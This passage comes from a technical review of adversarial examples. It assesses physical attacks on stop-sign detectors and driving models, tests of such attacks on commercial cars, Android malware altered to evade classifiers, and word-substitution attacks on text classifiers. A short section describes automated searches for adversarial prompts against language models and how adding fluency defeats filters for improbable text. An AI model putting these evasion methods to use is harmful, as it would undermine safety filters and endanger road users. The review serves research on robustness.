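Distance alone can remove most of the noise that PGD produces. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres. Each pixel of the distant sign averages about 25 pixels of the near one. If the pattern makes each pixel 8 brightness steps lighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel and about 1.6 steps remain. Compression then tends to discard such faint, fine detail. Large blocks of colour would survive, but people can see them,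 so attacks on physical objects are usually visible.

Some ordinary adversarial images still cause classification errors when photographed under easy conditions. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed such images, photographed them with a phone and found that classifiers could still get them wrong. But the phone faced the page almost straight on, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The experiment tested the effects of printing and photography, but hardly tested changes in distance or angle.

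In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered 100 photographs of stop signs by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the object detector YOLO recognised 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack similar to PGD. At 1.5 metres, it recognised 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. However, one attack aimed at a sign classifier worked better from farther away, probably because its pattern was coarser.

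Lu and colleagues also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. Their attacks had not tried to produce a pattern that works from most distances and angles, and they left open whether anyone could make one.

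### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues made such patterns with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one fixed picture, the search attacks the average over many random views of it:

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim T}\big[L(\tau(x'),t)+\lambda\,d(\tau(x'),\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or added camera noise, drawn from the distribution $T$. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the chosen wrong label $t$ a high probability. The distance $d$ measures the difference between the altered and original objects as they would appear on camera, in a colour space designed to match human perception, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $d$.

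Averaging the loss over views favours patterns that work moderately well in every view over patterns that work perfectly in only some. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in half of the views and 0.01 in the others. The loss in each view is the negative logarithm of this probability, and its average is 2.31. A pattern that achieves 0.6 in every view fools the model every time and has an average loss of 0.51.

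Athalye and colleagues first tested 1,000 altered photographs under simulated changes of size, angle, brightness and noise. On average, the model returned the attack's target label in 96.4% of the views. They then extended the method to three-dimensional objects by including rendering in the simulation, and 3D-printed two of the results, a turtle and a baseball. In 100 photographs of each object, a classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball as an espresso 59%. It labelled the turtle correctly in two photographs and the baseball in ten.

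These results show that an adversarial pattern can survive a change of viewpoint. However, making it work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. The search also needed white-box access to the classifier.

The distribution $T$ resembles a small operational profile, but it describes only how the object might appear in a camera image. The pattern on the turtle is as unlikely to arise by accident as any other attack pattern, so this method improves feasibility but not operational likelihood.

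### The stop-sign dispute

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, using a method they called robust physical perturbations (RP2). They report in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that a classifier misclassified the sign as the label they had chosen in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

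In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues ran two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the attackers' own images and videos. They report that both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They explain that a classifier's task is easier than a detector's. The classifier in the sticker experiment received a picture cropped closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle that the attack was supposed to withstand. A detector receives the whole scene and has to draw a box around the sign, and it often misplaces the box. By a common standard, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off by a third of the sign's width, and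 the pattern then appears in a different place than the attacker planned.

The experiment by Lu and colleagues is a good objection to the claim that the stickers would fool a car, because a car needs a detector. It is weaker evidence that detectors resist attack, because Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for a particular classifier. The experiment therefore tested whether a pattern made for one model also fools two others. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might not be immune, but they thought there were good reasons to doubt that a pattern could fool one reliably.

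Two months later, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced the counterexample themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, though the changes had to be large. The sticker group also adapted its method to detectors in 2018 and reported a success rate of about 63.5% at distances up to 30 feet (9 metres). The original stickers had not shown a danger to cars, but these stronger patterns could fool the kind of model cars use.

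Later attacks on signs and people mostly use adversarial patches. An attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, but the patch covers only a limited area, such as a sticker or the front of a T-shirt. Patches are easier to make than the turtle but usually easy to see. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead puts a dotted sticker on the camera. People looking at the road would notice nothing, but the attacker needs access to the camera rather than the object.

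### Whether a missed sign makes the car fail to stop

A detector's error matters on the road only if it changes what the car does. Driving software normally tracks an object over many frames, so a car can stop for a sign that it detects in only some of them. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published attacks would make a car drive past a stop sign.

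They printed full-size altered signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then measured how often each of four detectors recognised the sign at each distance and used these rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a route planner and controllers for steering and speed. The table shows the recognition rates for two of the detectors. The signs came from RP2 and a later attack called FTE.

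| Distance | YOLO v2: ordinary sign | YOLO v2: RP2 sign | YOLO v5: ordinary sign | YOLO v5: FTE sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99% | 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89% | 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
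| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine distances, RP2's success rate against YOLO v2 was 71.2%, the highest of the five combinations of attack and detector. But this rate is the average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, and much of the reported success came from the detectors' limited range. YOLO v2 never recognised even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so an ordinary sign scores 66% on the same measure. For YOLO v5, the figures are 41% with the attack and 26% without it.

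None of the attacks made the simulated car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. They hid the sign well only while it was far away, and the car recognised it in time to brake.

This result depends on how hard the car can brake. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues combined three tracking settings with two braking rates. The FTE sign caused violations in about 18% of runs, and every violation occurred with the gentler braking. A car braking gently needs about 36 metres to stop, compared with 20 under hard braking, and the attack worked at 36 metres. An ordinary sign is also hard to recognise at that distance, so gentle braking leaves little margin even without an attack.

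The simulator may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are, because it generated the detector's misses at random, independently for each frame. One of the trackers drops a sign after six missed frames in a row. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance that it misses all of any given six frames is 1 in 64. Real misses probably cluster, because the light and the angle change little from one frame to the next, and clustering makes six misses in a row more likely.

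Other targets were less safe. A patch on a pedestrian's T-shirt, also from earlier research, led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs. Earlier stop sign attacks treated all sizes of the sign as equally common. When Wang and colleagues designed them more realistically, around a car's braking distance and the sizes at which its camera sees the sign on approach, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, though it was only 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 miles per hour.

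### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their sign-recognition software secret, so an attacker has to compute a pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the car. Largely the same group tried this on four commercial car models from popular brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs.

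Researchers reproduced three attacks that use patterns to hide a sign from a car's detection system. They computed the patterns on two public detectors and drove cars towards each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park. Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in every run. The other two succeeded in every run, both hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when a pattern made for one model was tried on another.

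The total is more informative than any single failure, because an attack that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The claim that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also overstated. The figure includes all the cars sold by five brands, but Wang and colleagues tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

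The researchers suspected that the cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, whereas ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to memorise a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, whereas a fake sign needs to be recognised only once:

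$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

Hiding a sign requires the attack to succeed at every chance the detector has to see it, while faking one requires only a single success. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to attacks they had measured on public detectors. With full access to the detector, RP2's success at hiding stop signs fell from 57% to 6.6%. When patterns from another attack, SIB, were tried on detectors they were not made for, they hid a sign 12% of the time and produced a fake one 64% of the time. Fake signs may therefore be the more serious threat, but the tests on commercial cars did not include them.

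Sign memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks, because the only car fooled had it and the car without it resisted all six patterns tried on it. The formula also treats the chances as independent. If a pattern tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, as the results of three out of three and none out of three suggest, hiding a sign is easier than multiplying the chances implies.

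The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to recognise the signs. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 35 miles per hour it takes about three seconds, which gives the camera far fewer chances to recognise the sign, so some of the patterns that failed on the roof might work on a road.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car under real driving conditions. This is compatible with the later study by Wang and colleagues, in which one car was also reliably vulnerable. But an attack's success against one car is a poor guide to whether it will work on others. One of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced had worked on an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original paper, but it failed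 on all four cars they tested.

### Recent attacks on driving models

Some newer attacks target models that steer or plan a route directly from camera images. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, which uses a changing patch to control a vehicle's direction. In a physical test, the vehicle had instructions to go straight while a phone screen showed a sequence of patches for left, straight and right. The steering followed the patches, and the vehicle completed the whole sequence in both test environments.

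This is strong evidence that a patch can keep control as the vehicle's movement changes the view. The researchers had prepared the patches for changes in brightness, contrast, size and blur, much as expectation over transformation does. It is less clear that the attack would work at ordinary road distances, where a phone screen would cover very few pixels.

*Off the Rails* (2026) also describes its patches as physical, but it reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. On one recording, the patch raised the collision rate of two route planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, which could reflect a single extra collision in six scenes. The results over many recordings are more convincing, with the share of cases in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8%. Recorded images can show that a planner is sensitive to a patch, but they don't test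 whether the patch still works after it is printed and captured by a camera.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next. Its reasons include the stop-sign simulations and work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. The driving software evidently does not compensate for every model error.

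All these successes come from researchers' experiments. They are evidence that an attacker could fool some systems under the tested conditions, but they do not measure how often anyone has tried it on a public road.

### Failures in simulators and on physical vehicles

Most tests of driving software take place in simulators, because crashes there cause no physical damage. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) checked how well simulator results carry over to a physical vehicle. They used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, on an 11-metre indoor track, and built a simulated copy of both. They trained three kinds of network to keep the car in its lane, with separate versions for the simulator and the physical car.

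In normal driving, the steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths. Small delays and steering errors change the next image the camera takes, which changes the next command. A tool such as DeepTest, which checks the steering angle for one image at a time, cannot detect errors that build up in this way.

Stocco and colleagues then ran 642 laps with altered camera images. In most laps, the images had one of 19 common corruptions, including blur, fog and brightness changes, at five levels of severity. In the others, they had a computed adversarial pattern that pushed the steering left or right. The totals below combine the published counts for the three networks.

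| Alteration | Outcome | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | any failure | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |
| Corruption | left the track and did not recover | 152 of 285 (53%) | 191 of 285 (67%) |
| Adversarial pattern | any failure | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Adversarial pattern | left the track and did not recover | 28 of 36 (78%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

Corruptions caused only slightly more failures on the physical car than in the simulator, but the failures were more serious. The adversarial pattern was less effective on the physical car, and no configuration did worse there than in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to real images being noisier than clean simulated ones, and therefore harder to attack.

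Most of the difference comes from one network, Chauffeur, which failed eight of its twelve adversarial laps in the simulator and none on the track. Another network, DAVE-2, failed every adversarial lap in both settings. The physical and simulated cars used separately trained networks, which may also account for some of the gap.

The physical tests were also only partly physical, because software added the fog, the blur and the adversarial pattern to the images after the camera had taken them. An attacker would need access to the car's video feed to do the same, and one using a printed pattern would face further obstacles. The simulator therefore exaggerated the danger even of an attack made directly on the video feed.

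For accidental failures, the more worrying error is a test that passes in the simulator but fails on the track. Stocco and colleagues repeated 86 simulator passes on the track with a physical car, and 25 failed. The network's uncertainty, measured by how much its steering commands varied when parts of the network were switched off at random, helped predict which tests would fail. A tester who repeated only the 42 most uncertain tests would have found 21 of the 25 failures with about half the work. This is useful, but the evidence comes from one small car moving at walking pace on an empty track.

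A simulator can also be unrealistic because its scenery is too uniform. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses diffusion models to change the look of the road while a simulated car is driving. The study first removed any kind of change that would alter the correct driving action, which left 52. It then sorted these from familiar to very unfamiliar by how badly a VAE trained on ordinary driving images reconstructed the altered images.

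Unlike editing single photographs, this approach lets the tester see whether an error sends the car off the road. The VAE's scores are less useful, because scores of this kind predicted human judgements of validity poorly in Riccio and Tonella's study. A diffusion model also changes only the picture, so if it covers the road with snow, the simulated tyres grip as well as before. The test can therefore show whether the driving model misreads a snowy road, but not whether the car would slide on it.

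*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that tests a physical vehicle, with its real tyres and brakes, in simulated traffic, so that testers can stage near-collisions without risking a second car. In its adversarial tests, the other vehicles adapt to make driving harder for the vehicle under test. A crash in such a test involves real braking, but how often it would happen on a road depends on how often other drivers behave that way.

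## Text, malware and network traffic

An image file still shows a picture after an attack changes its pixels, even if no camera would have taken that picture. Programs, network traffic and sentences are easier to break. One changed byte can stop a program from running, a connection fails if its packets break the protocol, and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Fooling the classifier is also not enough, because the malware must still steal the data and the phishing message must still persuade its reader.

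### Feature space and problem space

Many security classifiers process a feature vector rather than the program itself. This vector is a list of numbers that describes the program, for example by recording which permissions it requests. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these vectors, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $x=\varphi(z)$.

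A gradient attack on such a classifier finds a change $\delta$ that makes it mislabel $x+\delta$. The attacker then needs a real program $z'$ with $\varphi(z')=x+\delta$. Such a program may not exist, and if it does, the attacker may be unable to find it, because $\varphi$ usually can't be inverted. Image attacks hardly face this problem if the attacker can edit the file and set each pixel independently.

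Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on the altered object:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does what it did before. Nobody can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so the attacker has to rely on a set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
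- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The first and last constraints state what feasibility requires of software. Preserved semantics serves as label preservation, because a program that no longer does any harm is not malware. Plausibility is close to naturalness. None of the four constraints concerns how often such a program would occur without an attacker.

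### A feature vector without a program

Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds in an Android app and labels the app malicious if the total is above zero. A piece of malware secretly sends expensive text messages. Its author wants to keep that function and lets a feature-space attack change any two other features.

| Version | Sends texts (+1.2) | Uses phone functions (+0.8) | Map screen (−2.3) | Reads location (+0.5) | Help page (−0.6) | Score |
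|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Feature-space attack | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Real app with a map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Real app with a map and a help page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |

The attack adds a map screen and deletes the phone functions, because these two changes lower the score most. But an app can't send texts without using the phone functions, so the malware author can only add the map screen. Every map screen available to copy also reads the phone's location, which raises the score again, and the classifier still catches the app. Only the help page brings the score below zero.

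Pierazzi and colleagues call unplanned changes like the location feature side-effect features. These changes, written $\eta$, leave the attacker with $x+\delta+\eta$ instead of $x+\delta$, and they can help or hurt the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack does. The converse holds if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with pixels, but it generally fails for software. A successful feature-space attack is therefore weak evidence of danger. Proving that no feature-space attack exists would be strong evidence of safety, but a gradient search that finds nothing doesn't prove this.

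### Android malware that still runs

The constraints make attacks harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that checks which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

Their program cuts pieces of code out of harmless apps, along with everything each piece needs to run. It inserts each piece into a minimal app to see which side-effect features come with it. It then adds pieces to the malware, choosing those that lower the classifier's score most, until the classifier labels the app harmless. Each piece sits behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never runs and the malware behaves as before. The conditions are hard logic problems, which keeps automatic clean-up tools from recognising that the code never runs.

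Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of about 170,000 apps and altered only malware that the classifier had caught. Both classifiers labelled every completed app harmless. The tool failed to complete between 10% and 27% of the apps, depending on the setting, which they attribute to bugs in the software they built on. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

This is good evidence that an attacker can satisfy the constraints at scale. It also weakens the case for measuring robustness by distance, because evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but the resulting apps differed little in size and similar measures.

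However, the attack assumes full knowledge of the classifier, and both classifiers analyze an app's code without running it. A detector that monitors the running app would observe the original malware's behavior. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the altered apps are plausible because nearly all the added code comes from real apps. They checked that the apps installed and started on an emulator, but no malware analyst judged whether they looked plausible.

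Preprocessing would probably remove what DeepXplore adds to an Android app's manifest. Pierazzi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier attack of the same kind, because a simple program can find and remove permissions that an app requests but never uses.

### Network flows

Intrusion detection systems often classify a network connection by features such as its number of packets, total bytes and average packet size. Ten packets with an average size of 500 bytes contain 5,000 bytes. If a gradient attack lowers the average to 450 without changing the other two numbers, no real connection can match the result. An attacker could lower the real average by splitting the data into more packets, but this also raises the packet count, adds header bytes and probably makes the connection last longer.

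*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives these dependencies as one reason gradient attacks are impractical against such systems. Outsiders also cannot access the model's gradients, and the systems are not designed to answer their queries. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), even some research on whether these attacks are practical considered only feature-space attacks. High success rates in that literature may therefore include many impossible connections. But an attacker may not need gradients. The 2026 paper reports the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model or any queries to it.

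### How word-substitution attacks work

Changes to an image's pixels can be too small to see, but a reader can see every changed word in a text. Most attacks on text classifiers therefore try to preserve the meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used black-box attack, and set three requirements for its output: people should give the changed text the same label as the original, the meaning should stay the same, and the language should be fluent.

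TextFooler first deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and measures how much the probability of the true label $y$ falls:

$$I_i=p_y(x)-p_y(x\setminus w_i)$$

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes an attack that replaces words in a text one at a time, starting with the word that matters most to the model's prediction. The attack collects candidate replacements with similar word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used) and picks the one that most lowers the probability the model assigns to the true label. It then moves on to the next word and continues until the model's predicted label changes.

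The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

TextFooler accepts a replacement word if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original word's vector is at least 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. In one film review, it changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike", and the model's label changed from positive to negative. The attack counts this as an error, although most readers would probably also consider the changed review negative.

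### Published attacks under stricter limits

The "motorbike" example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked two published attacks, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm. The genetic attack comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), whose first author also led the work on GenAttack. The 2018 paper reported a study in which people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

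Two sentences can differ in one word and mean opposite things, so Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, rather than whether the texts were similar. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the standard was an average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Judges who had to say whether a sentence was real or altered by TextFooler were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

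They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search. They added the grammar checker and used human ratings to set new minimum similarities of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences. The last two datasets in the table contain pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide how the second sentence in each pair relates to the first.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success | Success with all the stricter limits | Success without the word limit | Meaning rating, before and after |
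|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| MR film reviews (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | – |

The fourth column shows that the word limit accounts for most of the fall. Removing only the grammar checker raised success by about one or two percentage points. So TextFooler's high success rate depended mainly on accepting words that are not synonyms.

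Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym substitution that preserves meaning. This is slightly too strong, because a strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms whose embeddings happen to differ. The low rates may therefore understate how many real errors exist. The attack also cannot rephrase a whole sentence. Some of the remaining errors are convincing. In one review, changing "film" to "films" changed the predicted label.

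The experiment also showed that TextFooler's higher reported success rate than the genetic attack came from its looser limits. Under the same limits, the genetic search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. A text attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attack was allowed to change.

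### Larger human studies

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attacks fooled the classifier with language that was often unnatural and did not properly preserve the label. In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged texts from nine word-substitution attacks. The texts were short film and service reviews, which people had to classify as positive or negative.

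| Attack | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the recorded label for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

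TextFooler's result looks better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive. Most of TextFooler's texts therefore expose real errors in sentiment classification, although people find the texts odd.

BAE's results are nearly the opposite. Like CLARE and BERTAttack, it uses a language model to suggest words that fit a gap in the text. "Terrible" fits the gap in "the food was ___" as well as "excellent" does, so the new sentence can be fluent but mean the reverse. People found BAE's texts less suspicious than most, but they gave them the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Latent searches on images have the same weakness, since they can turn a 7 into a convincing 1.

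As in SCOOTER, participants knew to look for alterations, so the suspicion rates probably overstate how often a casual reader would notice them. The study also deliberately included similar numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words.

The study's findings on grammar may result from miscoded survey answers. According to the study, people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6% against 73.0%), and they saw fewer errors in heavily altered texts, although a grammar checker found more there. But participants were asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as "has errors", that would explain both results.

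Attacks on texts that make factual claims seem to do even worse, because changing a name or number can make a true claim false. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a contest in which teams had to change a classifier's answer without changing the message. Human judges found that only 11% of the entry's examples kept their meaning, far below the automatic BLEURT score. BLEURT averages over sentences, so reversing the meaning of one sentence in a long text barely lowers the score. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that 7% of the examples kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these examples targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes.

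### Prompts for language models

Language models that answer free-form prompts, including those of 2025 and 2026, accept any string of characters, so an automated search can try many strings and keep those that move the model towards an unwanted answer. Unless the objective also rewards fluency, the result tends to look like unrelated word fragments, for the same reason that PGD produces speckle in images.

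A second language model can measure how unusual such a string is. Suppose it typically gives each fragment of an ordinary question a probability of 1 in 20 and each fragment of the jumble 1 in 5,000. A jumble of 20 fragments is then about $10^{48}$ times less likely than a question of the same length, so practically no user would type it by accident.

An attacker can paste an adversarial string into a chat window, so these strings are much more feasible than an adversarial sticker on a road sign. A filter for improbable text may flag jumbled strings, but the attacker can add fluency to the search objective, much as Carlini and Wagner added detectors of adversarial images to theirs.

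Natural prompts vary in other ways. Users misspell words, leave out context, change their minds and return to a subject after a long conversation. Tests built from such prompts should find different failures than machine-found strings do, just as blurred images and gradient attacks expose different failures in image classifiers. This is an inference from the image experiments, and the overlap between the two sets of failures may vary by model. Prompts that testers invent may also differ from what users ask.

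### What real evaders do

Phishing, spam and malware offer a steady supply of real attackers, which road signs do not. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that these attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

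Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that have been known for decades.

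The pages that gave this system's detector trouble were unlike its training data. A filter like the one Dola and colleagues built, which discards unusual tests, would probably remove many similar pages from a test set.

The sample contains only pages near the decision boundary, so it would include pages from an attack that stops as soon as the label changes but miss those from one that continues until the detector is confidently wrong. The evidence that simple tricks are common is good, but the evidence that gradient attacks are absent is weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this limit. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

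Deployed systems give attackers less information than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers, and the first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attack like GenAttack, which needs the model's probabilities after every query, would get almost no usable feedback.

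Human skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much working time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of them gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

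Little evidence from the field has appeared since. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a 2023 talk in which two of the same researchers presented 11 evasion tactics that phishers use. The 2026 paper on network intrusion still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

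Attackers who do not use gradients may still find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly changes a file at random and keeps the version that works best. This attack is the same as the paper's gradient attack, but with random guesses in place of the gradient. The gradient mainly indicates which changes are worth trying, so an attacker without it would probably need more attempts. The number of attempts the defender allows then matters more than whether the model is secret.

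## Whether artificial examples predict or prevent failures in use

An input that no ordinary user would send may still be evidence of danger if an attacker can find the same weaknesses by random guessing as by gradient search. This is the main reason to use methods that ignore how likely their inputs are.

### The case for ignoring the distribution

An attacker changes the distribution of inputs. Someone can upload a speckle pattern every day even if it would arise by chance only once in $10^{236}$ pictures. Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong and 95% of an attacker's. If one input in a hundred comes from an attacker, those inputs cause about half of all errors. An operational profile measured before the attacks began would have given them a probability of practically zero.

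With a worst-case guarantee, the tester also doesn't need to estimate a distribution. If someone proves that a model gives a seed's correct label to every input within $\varepsilon$ of it, the model is right about every variant in that ball that keeps the seed's true label, whatever process produces the variant. Only a proof gives this guarantee, because the ball may still contain an error when PGD finds none. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. When PGD does find an error, the share of variants the model gets wrong could be one in a million, as for the daytime road sign described earlier, or nearly all of them.

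Norm balls are also convenient, because anyone can repeat a test with the same images and radius, and the altered images need no new labels. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM treated the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

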